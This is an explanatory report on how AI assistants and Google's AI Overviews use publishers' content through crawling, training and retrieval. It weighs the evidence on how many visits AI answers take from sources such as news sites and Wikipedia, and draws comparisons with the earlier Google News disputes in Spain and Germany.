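# Designing AI assistants that inform users without replacing the sources they rely on

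## How AI answers use sources and what the sources get back

An AI assistant is a system that answers questions in its own words. Some assistants are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Others are built into search engines, such as Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are short machine-written summaries that usually appear above the links on the results page. AI Mode is a conversational interface that gives an answer in place of the list of links. All of these assistants depend on material that other people wrote, including newspaper articles, encyclopedia entries, forum threads, government notices and blogs. The sites, publishers and communities behind that material are the assistant's sources.

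People who ask assistants questions get answers in seconds, without opening and comparing several pages. But many sources depend on visits. If readers stop coming, these sources may lose their funding or volunteers, and assistants would then have less to draw on.

### From a published article to an answer

Suppose a town council votes to double the property tax on empty houses. A newspaper reporter attends the meeting, reads the forty-page ordinance, calls the tax assessor to ask how the town will treat inherited houses, and publishes an article. A week later, a woman asks an AI assistant whether she owes the new tax on her late mother's home.

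Before any assistant can use the article, a program called a crawler has to copy it. Crawlers follow links from page to page and save what they find. A site can post a plain-text file named robots.txt that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages, a convention Martijn Koster devised in 1994. Compliance is voluntary under the convention's standard, *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022). *RFC 9309* describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that the rules do not authorise access.

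One company may send several crawlers to the same newspaper for different reasons. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect pages that may go into training its models, OAI-SearchBot to find pages for ChatGPT's search answers, and ChatGPT-User to open a page when a user's question calls for it. A site can block GPTBot and still admit OAI-SearchBot. If it admits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for training and search. OpenAI also says that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person triggers each visit.

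The copied article may then go into a training dataset. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a pre-publication report of May 2025, describes how developers assemble one. They scrape pages themselves or download collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages. They filter out duplicates and poor text, then strip "next" buttons, "Read more" prompts and, in some cases, the name of the author or copyright owner from what is left. Some developers also train the model more often on collections they value, such as Wikipedia. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the text in the dataset, and after each round the software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to bring the predictions closer to the actual text.

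Afterwards, the article usually has only a slight influence on those weights, mixed with the influence of everything else in the dataset, but models sometimes memorise text. Researchers gave one of Meta's models the first word of Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and the model gave "green" a probability of 20% and each later word more than 90%. AI companies told the Copyright Office that such memorisation is rare and unintended. The Office replied that even a rate of about 1%, which one study found for the model GPT-J, may not be trivial when the dataset holds more than 200 million documents.

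Training does little to help an assistant answer the woman with the inherited house. A model whose training ended before the council voted cannot have learned the rule, and a later model's training data may include it only once or twice among billions of other pages. So the assistant looks the rule up. Engineers call this grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a term that researchers affiliated with Facebook coined. The model turns the question into search queries, the system runs them, and the text of the best results goes into the model's prompt along with the question. In the Copyright Office's example, a user asks which show won the Outstanding Drama award at the 2024 Emmys. Claude can write a query, send it to the search engine Brave, pull the full text of articles from CBS, Billboard and others, and use them to answer.

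Google also uses what it calls query fan-out, in which the model generates several related searches at once. A question about a lawn full of weeds may set off searches for herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. The tax question might bring up the newspaper article, the council's own notice and a forum thread from a neighbouring town, and the answer might blend all of them. Some systems don't search live, and their developers copy material into a database beforehand. The researchers who introduced RAG, for example, downloaded Wikipedia and cut it into 100-word pieces. The Copyright Office observes that the system copies the retrieved text in either case.

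Finally, the model writes an answer telling the woman that heirs owe nothing extra for the first year if they file a form by March, and it adds a link to the newspaper. Google describes such links as prominent and clickable, and says they support the information in the response. But a reader who believes the answer has little reason to follow the link. If the woman doesn't click, she still benefits from the reporter's afternoon of work, but the newspaper receives only an automated visit.

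### Why training and grounding differ

The law may treat training and grounding differently. In the United States, the fair use defence permits some unlicensed copying, and it is easier to establish where the copying is "transformative", meaning roughly that it serves a new purpose. The Copyright Office considers that training a general model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative. It considers grounding less likely to be transformative when the output summarises or abridges the retrieved work, and gives news articles as its example. Its reasoning is based on how the system selects the work. In training, the tax article is one item among millions, used for tasks that may have nothing to do with tax, whereas a retrieval system selects the article because it answers the question.

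British regulators draw a similar distinction. In its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to give publishers controls over training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) and grounding. Many respondents to its consultation had wanted a separate control for each, arguing that a publisher might reasonably accept one use and refuse another.

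Training uses the article long before anyone asks about the tax, and no single article matters much to the finished model. Grounding uses it each time a reader asks, when that reader might otherwise have visited the site. For news, then, most of the threat to visits comes from grounding. For older, more settled knowledge, training can also reduce visits, because a trained model can often explain a programming error or a chemistry problem without fetching anything, and may then show no link. The first businesses that chatbots visibly hurt, in 2023, were Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and the homework-help company Chegg, according to the UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

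### What a visit brings

For a newspaper, a visit is mainly a chance to earn money. Agarwal and Sen, in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, list advertising revenue, new subscribers and a larger audience as the benefits of visits. A newspaper behind a paywall may earn nothing from a new reader's first click, but the click is how that reader finds the subscription offer. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), a survey of the social problems that AI search assistants raise, notes that site owners would no longer know how many people had seen their work.

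Wikipedia sells neither advertising nor subscriptions. It relies on volunteers to write it and donors to fund it, and it finds both among its readers. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the encyclopedia, announced that human visits had fallen. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and individual donors.

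Forums get their content from visitors. Someone posts a problem and gets a reply that later visitors can find and correct. When the same person asks an assistant instead, the exchange stays private, so even an excellent answer doesn't create a public thread.

Lawyers, doctors, scholars and artists often publish to build a reputation that brings them work, rather than to earn money from the page itself. An artist told the Copyright Office that she had posted her art online "to build my career" and now felt sick that others could use it without her permission. An answer that names such people prominently may give them some of the benefit of a visit to their page. It does much less for a newspaper that depends on advertising, because advertisers don't pay the newspaper for being named in someone else's summary.

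Some publishers don't need readers to visit their sites. A town council publishes a notice about a rule so that homeowners will learn it, and an assistant that passes the rule on correctly helps the council inform them.

Automated visits do not make up for lost readers. Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion views of Wikipedia by crawlers, AI bots and other automated visitors in 2025. That year, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8%. Automated visitors do not donate, and each request uses the site's servers.

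### The exchange of indexing for traffic

Search engines were copying other people's pages long before AI assistants existed, and most publishers welcomed it. The News Media Alliance, a trade body for publishers, describes the exchange in its response to the CMA. Publishers let Google crawl and index their sites, so Google could offer a comprehensive catalogue of the web. In return, publishers gained visibility and visitors from whom they could earn money. Visits that arrive through a link on another service are called referral traffic, and search was the largest source of it for many sites.

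This exchange depended more on the layout of the results page than on any negotiated contract. Searchers saw a title, a line or two of text and a link, and had to visit the site to read the answer. The UCLA Anderson Review compares the old Google to a directory and calls these visits from the directory to the site the business model of the open web.

When an AI answer is complete, the reader no longer has to open the article it draws on, though the search company still depends on that article. The result is a zero-click search, in which the user visits no outside website. *The Tiger Awakes*, an analysis of the CMA's measures by the law firm Steptoe, calls AI Overviews and AI Mode "more of a one-way street". Publishers also had little power to renegotiate. For years, a site that blocked Google's crawler to stay out of AI answers would also have disappeared from ordinary search results, a problem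 that newer opt-outs are meant to ease.

How far an answer breaks the exchange depends on what the person wanted and how complete the answer is. Someone who searches for the newspaper by name wants the newspaper itself, so a summary is no use to her. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, Padilla, Lam and colleagues followed the browsing of about 2,000 Americans who took up chatbots in 2023. These users' searches containing words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, while their searches for a particular website held steady. An answer saying only that the council has changed the tax and that inherited houses have special terms would still give the woman good reason to open the article.

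### Substitution and complementarity

Economists call two goods substitutes when having one makes people want less of the other, and complements when it makes them want more. An AI answer is a substitute for a source if it satisfies the need that would otherwise have led the user there, and a complement if it makes the user more likely to visit the source or contribute to it.

Google argues that its AI features complement the websites they draw on. Its guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, describes AI Overviews as a "jumping off point" for exploring links. Google suggests elsewhere that AI features can reach people more inclined to stay on a site, subscribe or buy. Agarwal and Sen tested part of this argument in a field experiment with more than 1,000 American users. They found fewer clicks where summaries appeared, and no sign that the remaining visits were longer or more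 engaged.

A single AI answer can both take readers away from a newspaper and bring it new ones. A woman who has inherited a house might read a summary of the newspaper's article on tax rules and stop there, while an accountant who reads the same summary notices which newspaper covers tax rules and signs up for its newsletter. The newspaper's overall gain or loss depends on what all such readers do compared with what they would have done without the summary. The newspaper loses nothing when someone who would never have opened the article reads a summary of it.

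### From lost visits to worse answers

The worry about AI assistants and their sources is a chain of three claims: answers replace visits to the sources, sources that lose visits produce less or worse work, and later answers suffer because assistants have poorer material to learn from and retrieve.

Publishers usually emphasize the first two. The European Publishers Council told the CMA that Google's AI uses risk reducing referral traffic, weakening publishers' income and undermining long-term investment in journalism. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* extends the argument to an outcome in which creators stop writing and both the web and the models lack new material. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models the same idea mathematically, with traffic funding production and AI answers diverting that traffic. The evidence so far covers only part of this argument. *Impact of AI Search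 Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), for example, estimates that AI Overviews cut search visits to English Wikipedia articles by about 5%. Its warning about weaker incentives is a prediction, since it measures only visits.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. Visits may fall for some sources and not for others. Padilla and colleagues found no significant decline at the 500 largest websites but a steep decline among millions of small ones. A national newspaper might therefore survive a change that forces a local newspaper to close.

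Sources may also keep producing as much when visits fall, or produce less for unrelated reasons. In The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, one contributor reports that new registrations fell by 36% between 2016 and 2025 while the number of edits rose. The same writer doubts that AI explains the loss of readers, and gives more weight to younger people scrolling instead of searching. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) describes how quality could fall without any loss of visits, because writers who use AI tools benefit from the good work of others that the tools draw on and so may put less effort into their own.

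A fall in production does not necessarily harm later answers. If ten outlets report the same fact, an assistant can lose nine of them and still get it right, though it can no longer check the tenth against the others. *When Search Eats the Web* cites a rival model in which AI takes over the easy tasks and training on users' contributions can raise overall quality. Answers can also get worse without any fall in production, since good publishers may keep writing but block crawlers.

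If the newspaper in the town tax example closed, an assistant could still retrieve the forty-page ordinance and summarise it well. But it would not have the assessor's comments about inherited houses, because nobody would have phoned to get them.

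## How many visits an AI answer takes away

A website's own traffic figures cannot show how many visits an AI answer has taken away. The site can count the readers who came, but not those who would have come if the answer had not appeared. Visits may also fall because a big story ended or because readers moved to social media. Comparing searches that show an AI Overview with searches that don't can mislead too, because Google tends to show Overviews for questions that a summary can answer. An experiment avoids both problems by hiding Overviews from randomly chosen users and changing nothing else.

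### Hiding Overviews from real users

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran such an experiment with 1,065 Americans recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. All said that Google was their main search engine and that they browsed in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026.

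The extension also sorted them into groups at random. In the control group, 396 people saw Google's ordinary results page, with an Overview whenever Google supplied one. For another 374 people, the extension removed each Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. More than 95% of people in both the control group and the hidden-Overview group later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

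Agarwal and Sen circulated a draft in April 2026 and revised it in June. The June figures below come from PPC Land, an online marketing news site. The click figures are for searches that showed an Overview, or would have shown one if the extension had not removed it.

| | April draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in the control and hidden-Overview groups | 70,132 | 68,089 |
| Share of searches that triggered an Overview | 42% | 41% |
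| Outside clicks per search, Overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Outside clicks per search, Overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Loss of outside clicks | 38% | 39.8% |
| Zero-click searches, Overview shown | 72% | 73% |
| Zero-click searches, Overview hidden | 54% | 54% |

An outside click means a click on an unpaid link to another website, so a search that leads only to an advertiser's site still counts as zero-click. On the April figures, Overviews reduced clicks to other websites by about 23 for every 100 searches that showed one, and raised the number of zero-click searches from 54 in every 100 to 72. About three-quarters of those zero-click searches would therefore have been zero-click without Overviews. Some people, such as those checking a spelling or a kick-off time, may never have needed a website, so a high zero-click rate is weak evidence of harm by itself.

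Clicks on advertisements stayed at about 0.02 per search whether or not the Overview appeared, although Agarwal and Sen caution that the experiment could have missed a small change.

More than half of the searches triggered no Overview, so the extension had nothing to remove. Agarwal and Sen used these searches as a placebo test. If the extension itself had changed people's behaviour, or if chance had put people who click more in the hidden-Overview group, that group would also have clicked more on these searches. In the April draft, the hidden-Overview group made 0.66 outside clicks per unaffected search and the control group made 0.63, a difference small enough to be chance.

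The effect also appeared when the researchers switched the groups. About 60% of participants kept the extension after the two weeks, and the researchers then hid Overviews from the control group and showed them to the others. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen told the podcast host Seufert that the results were "pretty consistent" across both periods.

Most of the lost clicks came from people looking for information. According to PPC Land, the June revision classes 71% of searches as informational, and hiding the Overview added an average of 0.26 outside clicks per informational search that would have shown one. The revision found no clear effect on searches for a particular website or for something to buy, but these were far fewer and the estimates are noisy. In the April draft, Overviews also reduced clicks more among people over 37 and among people comfortable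 using AI tools.

The Overview's position on the page seems to matter a great deal. More than 80% of the Overviews in the April draft appeared above every ordinary result. On those searches, people made 0.32 outside clicks per search with the Overview and 0.60 without it. The top-ranked result lost the most, falling from 0.23 clicks per search to 0.12. When the Overview appeared lower down, hiding it made almost no difference, with 0.68 outside clicks per search when it was shown and 0.69 when it was hidden.

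Agarwal and Sen randomised whether people saw the Overview, but Google chose where it went on the page. Clicks were high on pages where the Overview appeared lower down. The lower position may have given websites their clicks back, or Google may put Overviews lower down for searches where people were going to click anyway. Only an experiment that moved the same Overview up and down could separate the two explanations.

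According to the April draft, people in the AI Mode group made the fewest outside clicks, at 0.36 per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches in the control group and 0.64 in the hidden-Overview group. The gap may be larger than it looks, because Agarwal and Sen counted each AI Mode conversation as one search, however many questions it contained.

This comparison is much weaker than the one between the control and hidden-Overview groups, because many people refused to keep using AI Mode. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a rival one that forced Google back to a plain list of links. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode more than those who left, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. The experiment also sent every search to AI Mode, including those for which nobody would choose a conversation. Agarwal and Sen call the result exploratory.

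### The loss across all searches

A 38% loss on searches that show an Overview means a smaller loss overall, because many searches show none. If *p* is the share of searches with an Overview, the April averages give:

- outside clicks per search with Overviews = 0.38*p* + 0.63(1 − *p*)
- outside clicks per search without Overviews = 0.61*p* + 0.63(1 − *p*)

At the 42% in the April draft, the totals are 0.525 and 0.622, so Overviews remove about 16% of all outside clicks.

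The answer depends heavily on *p*, and estimates of *p* vary widely. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found Overviews on about 18% of searches by a panel of Americans in March 2025. At the high end, Aral and colleagues found them on 67% of a set of queries the researchers had selected (cited in Agarwal and Sen).

| Share of searches with an Overview | Clicks per 1,000 searches without Overviews | Clicks per 1,000 searches with Overviews | Loss |
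|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 626 | 585 | 7% |
| 42% | 622 | 525 | 16% |
| 67% | 617 | 463 | 25% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies used different kinds of queries. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries through Google in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared on 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions and only 9.5% of the others, for an overall rate of 13.7%. Trending queries are often just the name of a person or team. The 42% figure comes from participants' own searches, so it is the best guide to ordinary use, at least on desktop computers.

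The calculation also assumes that each Overview takes away the same number of clicks however common Overviews become. If Google already shows them where they answer best, the next ones it adds may satisfy fewer people and take fewer clicks from websites. The calculation holds clicks on the remaining searches at 0.63 and assumes that people search just as often with Overviews as without. It also treats paid volunteers on desktop Chrome as typical of everyone, although many people search on phones. The loss could be larger on a phone's small screen, where an Overview can push the links further out of sight, but this experiment didn't measure it.

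The 16% figure can be checked in two ways with data from the April draft. Across all searches, the control group made 0.52 outside clicks per search, 19% fewer than the 0.64 in the hidden-Overview group. This slightly overstates the loss because it includes a chance difference between the groups on searches that the extension didn't change. Over the full two weeks, the control group made about 51 outside clicks per person, about 15% fewer than the 60 in the hidden-Overview group. A loss of roughly one outside click in six is therefore a fair estimate for these users in early 2026.

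### Wikipedia's search visits

Wikipedia allows a different kind of comparison because it publishes its traffic and covers the same subjects in many languages. Google added Overviews to standard search for Americans in May 2024, before it offered them in most other countries. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan therefore compared traffic to English articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages. They used a method called difference-in-differences, attributing any extra fall in English traffic to Overviews if the two had previously followed the same trend.

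An April 2026 version of Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's paper put the loss at about 15% of visits to English articles. Xu and colleagues quote that figure, but an October revision replaced it with much lower estimates of 5.45% when comparing English with German and 4.82% when comparing English with French.

Much of the difference seems to come from how the April version handled the size of English Wikipedia. It compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese by the number of views lost, not the percentage. The average English article fell from 1,458 daily views to 1,216, a loss of 242, while the average article in the other languages fell from about 153 to 133, a loss of 21. Subtracting 21 from 242 leaves a loss equal to 15% of English traffic. But English articles had nearly ten times as many views to begin with. In percentage terms, English fell by 17% and the others by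 about 14%, which leaves only about 4% to attribute to Overviews.

The October version compares percentages, uses around half a million articles, and counts only visits from search engines. Its estimate of about 5% is the better one, but it depends on which language English is compared with. A comparison with Japanese Wikipedia, over a shorter period, gives 16.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat that result as support for the direction of the effect and rely on German and French for its size, because Japanese Wikipedia's audience differs more from English Wikipedia's than the German and French audiences do.

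The method also assumes that English and German traffic would have kept moving together if Overviews had never arrived, which nobody can observe. The margin for error is fairly narrow. In Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's tests, the result holds if traffic in the two languages drifted apart after Overviews arrived by up to 40% of the largest drift between them beforehand (35% for French).

A 5% loss for Wikipedia is compatible with the much larger losses in the browser experiment because the 5% is an average over all of English Wikipedia's readers. Many readers around the world had no Overviews, and even American readers saw them on only some searches. The loss still comes to about 100 million search visits a month. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher selling advertisements would have earned between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month from that many page views. Their estimate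 may be low, since a reader who arrives from Google often goes on to other articles, and those views are lost too.

The Wikimedia Foundation reported in 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8%. This figure compares one year with another and has no comparison group, so it reflects every reason people had for reading less of Wikipedia, from chatbots to short videos. It also covers readers who arrive by any route, whereas the 5% covers only search. Subtracting the 5% from the 8% therefore would not give the share due to other causes.

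### What people do after a search

Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center monitored the browsing of 900 American adults, with their permission, throughout March 2025. These people visited Google results pages 91,121 times. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only about 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

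Google dismissed Pew's first report of these results, in July 2025, for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. The study does have weaknesses. The Pew researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost an Overview. Overviews also didn't appear at random, so they may have appeared on searches where people click less anyway. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of each query and for differences between people, and still found a strong association between Overviews and fewer clicks. They don't claim that Overviews caused the difference.

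The later experiment gives some reason to trust the comparison. When the extension hid the Overviews, people clicked almost as often on searches that would have shown one (0.61 times per search) as on the rest (0.66). So at least for those users, Google was not simply showing Overviews on searches where people rarely click anyway. If the same held in 2025, Overviews caused most of the gap that Pew found.

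Citations also brought few visits in both studies. In Pew's data, cited sources received about one click for every eight on the ordinary results below. Links inside Overviews received about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

Neither study can count the searches that never happen because people ask a chatbot instead. Padilla and colleagues' study of new chatbot users comes closer, and it found steep losses at small websites. But people choose when to start using a chatbot, so something else may change their browsing at the same time. For example, starting a programming course may lead a student to adopt ChatGPT and change her browsing in the same week. The study is therefore better evidence of which visits are at risk than of exactly how many have been lost.

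Marketing firms have published larger figures. According to PPC Land, Ahrefs found that Overviews cut clicks to top-ranking pages by 34.5% in 2025 and by 58% in a follow-up in February 2026. The agency Seer Interactive found that, on queries with Overviews, clicks on ordinary results fell by 61% and clicks on advertisements fell by 68% between June 2024 and September 2025. The randomised experiment found no change in advertisement clicks, so Seer's figures probably include changes that have little to do with Overviews.

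The figures also vary a great deal. The click rate Seer reported for these queries recovered from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026). The same article notes that Seer's new chart shows 1.8% for July 2025, while an earlier report gave 0.57%.

### Google's reply

Google says that websites have not lost traffic overall. Its head of search, Reid (2025), wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks from ordinary results had been "relatively stable year-over-year" and that people were searching more than ever. Reid also said that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", where the user does not quickly return to the results, and that outside reports of steep declines relied on flawed methods and isolated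 examples. But Reid never explained what "relatively stable" means, as Pixel Envy's blog post *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* complains.

Total traffic can stay stable even if Overviews take away many clicks. If Overviews remove 16% of outside clicks and the number of searches grows by about 18%, total clicks stay about the same, but websites get fewer visits than they would have from the same searches without Overviews. Reid's comparison also starts in August 2024, about three months after Americans got Overviews, so it leaves out any clicks lost before then. And some kinds of site can lose visits while others gain them, even if the total is stable. In a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, members reported a median fall of 10% in visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025, according to Xu and colleagues.

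Google's case would be stronger if Overviews were the reason people search more. In the April draft, people whose Overviews were hidden made about five fewer searches over two weeks than the control group's average of 98. The margin of error is wide, from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more, so the experiment doesn't rule out that Overviews increase searching. But any extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks. On searches that would have triggered an Overview, people whose Overviews were hidden made 7.6 more outside clicks over the two weeks than the control group's average of 16.

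A better argument for Google is that, without Overviews, some people might have left for ChatGPT, which could have sent websites even fewer visits. Seufert says people at Google have made this case to him, arguing that their business was under threat and they had to respond. The experiment cannot test this argument, because hiding Overviews for two weeks does not show how many users Google would have lost without them over two years.

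The claim about quality is easier to check. If Overviews mainly remove visits from people who would have glanced at a page and left, the remaining visits should be better on average. For the June revision, Agarwal and Sen measured how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. The first measure is close to Google's definition of a quality click. PPC Land reports no meaningful difference between the groups on any of the three, which suggests the lost visits were about as good as the ones that remained.

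Google could still be right about a narrower claim, because the experiment recorded too few clicks on links inside Overviews to test them separately, and the researchers could not see whether visitors went on to buy anything. Google has far more data and could publish it.

Google has recently begun to release some data. In June 2026 it gave site owners a report on how often their pages appeared in AI features. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) lists these appearances but no clicks. In July, Google executive Nick Fox said that AI features send websites billions of clicks a week, but Southern (2026) pointed out in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* that nobody outside the company could check this figure. Google added clicks to the report on 1 December.

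Google now says that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI features get a higher click rate there than in search overall. This figure counts every site equally, regardless of size. In an early check, *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) reports that most of the sites examined did not get a higher click rate from AI features, but warns that they are not a fair sample. Another early check, *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026), found that the combined click rate from AI features across ten sites was less than half that from web search.

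More click data would not show how many visits AI answers take away. A click rate is the share of people who followed a link after seeing it, and it doesn't show what they would have done without an AI Overview on the page. Wilson-Beales notes that the reports cannot show how much traffic AI has displaced. A site can't find out by opting out of AI features, as British rules now allow, because Google can still answer the question from other sites' pages.

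Google no longer describes every website as safe from being replaced by AI. *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that, in a November 2026 interview, Reid said people want "AI and the web" and gave examples of sites that AI can easily replace and others that it can't.

### What users get in return

Agarwal and Sen found no detectable improvement in users' ratings from AI Overviews to offset the lost visits. At the end of the experiment, participants rated their satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. The control group and the hidden-Overview group both gave average ratings of about 4 out of 5 on all three.

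This makes a large benefit unlikely. The same survey did show a big change for AI Mode, where ratings fell by 0.87 to 1.15 points in the June revision, according to PPC Land. Ratings fell this much even though the people who disliked AI Mode most had probably already left.

The study could easily have missed a small benefit. Agarwal told Seufert that an Overview might make a search slightly more convenient without the person remembering it two weeks later. People were also rating Google as a whole, and most of the control group's searches didn't show an Overview. People in the hidden-Overview group hadn't noticed that the Overviews were gone, so they couldn't have missed them.

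Time saved is the most obvious benefit of this kind. Suppose each Overview saves 20 seconds. Someone who makes 98 searches in two weeks, 42% of them with an Overview, would save about 14 minutes. Few people would change a rating from 4 to 5 because of that, but across hundreds of millions of users the total would be enormous. The published results cover how long people stayed on the websites they visited, but not how long they took to find what they wanted.

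People's behavior suggests that they got something from the Overviews. They could have scrolled past, but in 18 more searches out of every 100 they visited no other site. Agarwal's own explanation, however, is that people pay attention to whatever is at the top of the page and are just as happy with ordinary links there. If so, the clicks mostly reflect position and are weak evidence of which page people would choose.

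The ratings don't measure whether people came away with correct information, either. People may be satisfied with a wrong summary if they believe it, or with a bad website they click through to. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 individual claims from Overviews against the cited pages. They found that 4.1% conflicted with the cited page and another 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve.

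The amounts per participant are small. Each participant saved perhaps a quarter of an hour, if the guess of 20 seconds is right, and other websites received seven or eight fewer visits. The user benefits from the saved time immediately, while the loss to the websites depends on what they would have done with the visits.

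## What disputes over news aggregators and search snippets showed

Publishers and search companies were arguing about lost visits long before AI answers existed. News aggregators such as Google News list headlines from many outlets, usually with a link and a sentence or two from each article. Search engines show similar extracts, called snippets, under the links in their results. Publishers complained that people read the extracts and skipped the articles. Google replied that the extracts sent people to articles they would never have found otherwise. Several of these disputes ended with one side abruptly removing the links or extracts, which let researchers see how visits changed.

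An extract can substitute for the article, but it can also lead a reader to an article she wouldn't have known about, or save her searching time that she then spends reading. Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, compare this market-expansion effect with substitution using a simple model. In a simplified version, a reader with an hour for news opens *n* pages on publishers' sites without an aggregator. With one, she opens *g* pages through its links and *d* pages that she finds in other ways. The aggregator is a complement to publishers if *d* + *g* is at least *n*, and a substitute if it is less. Google could point to *g*, the visits it sent, and publishers could point to the fall from *n* to *d*, but settling the argument requires comparing the two.

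### The closure of Google News in Spain

In 2014, Spain passed a law requiring aggregators to pay publishers for showing links with extracts. Publishers could not waive the fee, so no outlet could undercut the others by offering its articles free. Google, which ran no advertisements on Google News, said the fee would make the service unprofitable and closed the Spanish edition on 16 December 2014.

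*What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2016) compared daily visits to 46 news outlets in Spain with visits to 30 in France, where Google News stayed open. The draft estimated that the closure of Google News in Spain reduced visits to the Spanish outlets by 11%. The published version gives a range of 8% to 14%, with larger losses at outlets that had fewer visits to begin with. It also reports signs that the Spanish outlets' advertising revenue fell.

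France is an awkward comparison for that winter because gunmen attacked the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris three weeks after the closure, and visits to French news sites jumped. Calzada and Gil adjusted for that week, but their draft estimate rises to between 17% and 20% if they assume the two countries had the same long-term trend.

Athey and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing Spaniards who had used Google News with Spaniards who had not. They used browsing records from desktop users of Microsoft products who had agreed to share their data for research. They matched each of 2,317 Google News users with a non-user who read similar amounts and kinds of news after the closure. Since neither person had Google News by then, similar reading suggested similar tastes, so any difference in their reading before the closure was probably due to Google News.

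The table shows how much more or less the Google News users read on publishers' sites than their matches did while the service was still running.

| Pages viewed | All publishers | 20 largest | Smaller outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | +10% | +2% (could be chance) | +26% |
| Articles | +29% | +20% | +45% |
| Home pages | −9% | −14% | +5% (could be chance) |

Readers of a large newspaper already know its name and often start at its home page. Google News sent them straight to articles instead, so the newspaper gained about as many article views as it lost home-page views. It could still lose money, because home pages bring in a large share of advertising revenue. This may help explain why the association of Spain's big newspapers campaigned for the law while another publishers' association opposed it. Few people think to visit a small outlet's home page, so readers often found such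 outlets through Google News headlines. After Google News closed in Spain, its former users read less breaking news and fewer stories that their favourite outlets covered thinly.

The two studies disagree about how the closure of Google News affected direct visits to news sites. Calzada and Gil found that these visits fell by 14% and suggested that Google News had made outlets better known. Athey and colleagues found that Google News users went directly to publishers more often after the service closed. Their evidence is stronger on this point because they followed individual people. Calzada and Gil had only monthly figures for how visitors arrived, and they found falls of 10% to 14% by every route, including social media. A general dip in Spanish news reading could have produced much the same pattern.

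More visits to small outlets don't necessarily mean more reporting. Calzada and Gil cite research by Cagé and colleagues on 84 French news outlets, which found that half of the outlets' online content was copied. If small outlets mostly rewrite others' stories, an aggregator that helps them may reduce the reward for original reporting. *Competing for Attention on Information Platforms* also questions the general idea that platforms help small firms. It argues that this idea applies better to platforms that match buyers with products than to news aggregators, where outlets compete for the same readers' attention.

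### German publishers without snippets

A 2013 German law let publishers charge for extracts longer than a headline and a few words. Unlike the Spanish law, it let them waive payment. In 2014, VG Media, a consortium of about 200 publishers, demanded money from Google. Google then asked publishers for a free licence and, from 23 October, showed only headlines for those that refused.

Axel Springer, Germany's biggest news publisher, refused to let Google show snippets from four of its websites but gave in after two weeks. It said clicks from Google search had fallen by 40% and visits from Google News by 80%, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2014). Its chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, said the company would have "shot [itself] out of the market" by continuing.

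The fall in total visits was much smaller. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* estimates a loss of 8% at Axel Springer's outlets and no significant loss across all the German outlets that refused. The company's own figures count only visits that came through Google, so they would show a larger fall in any case. A large loss also supported the company's case to regulators for curbing Google's power.

Even the 8% is weak evidence that snippets increase news reading overall. Axel Springer's bare headlines appeared beside competitors' headlines that still had text and pictures, so some of its lost readers probably went to those competitors. A publisher can need snippets because its rivals have them, even if they would all get more visits with no snippets.

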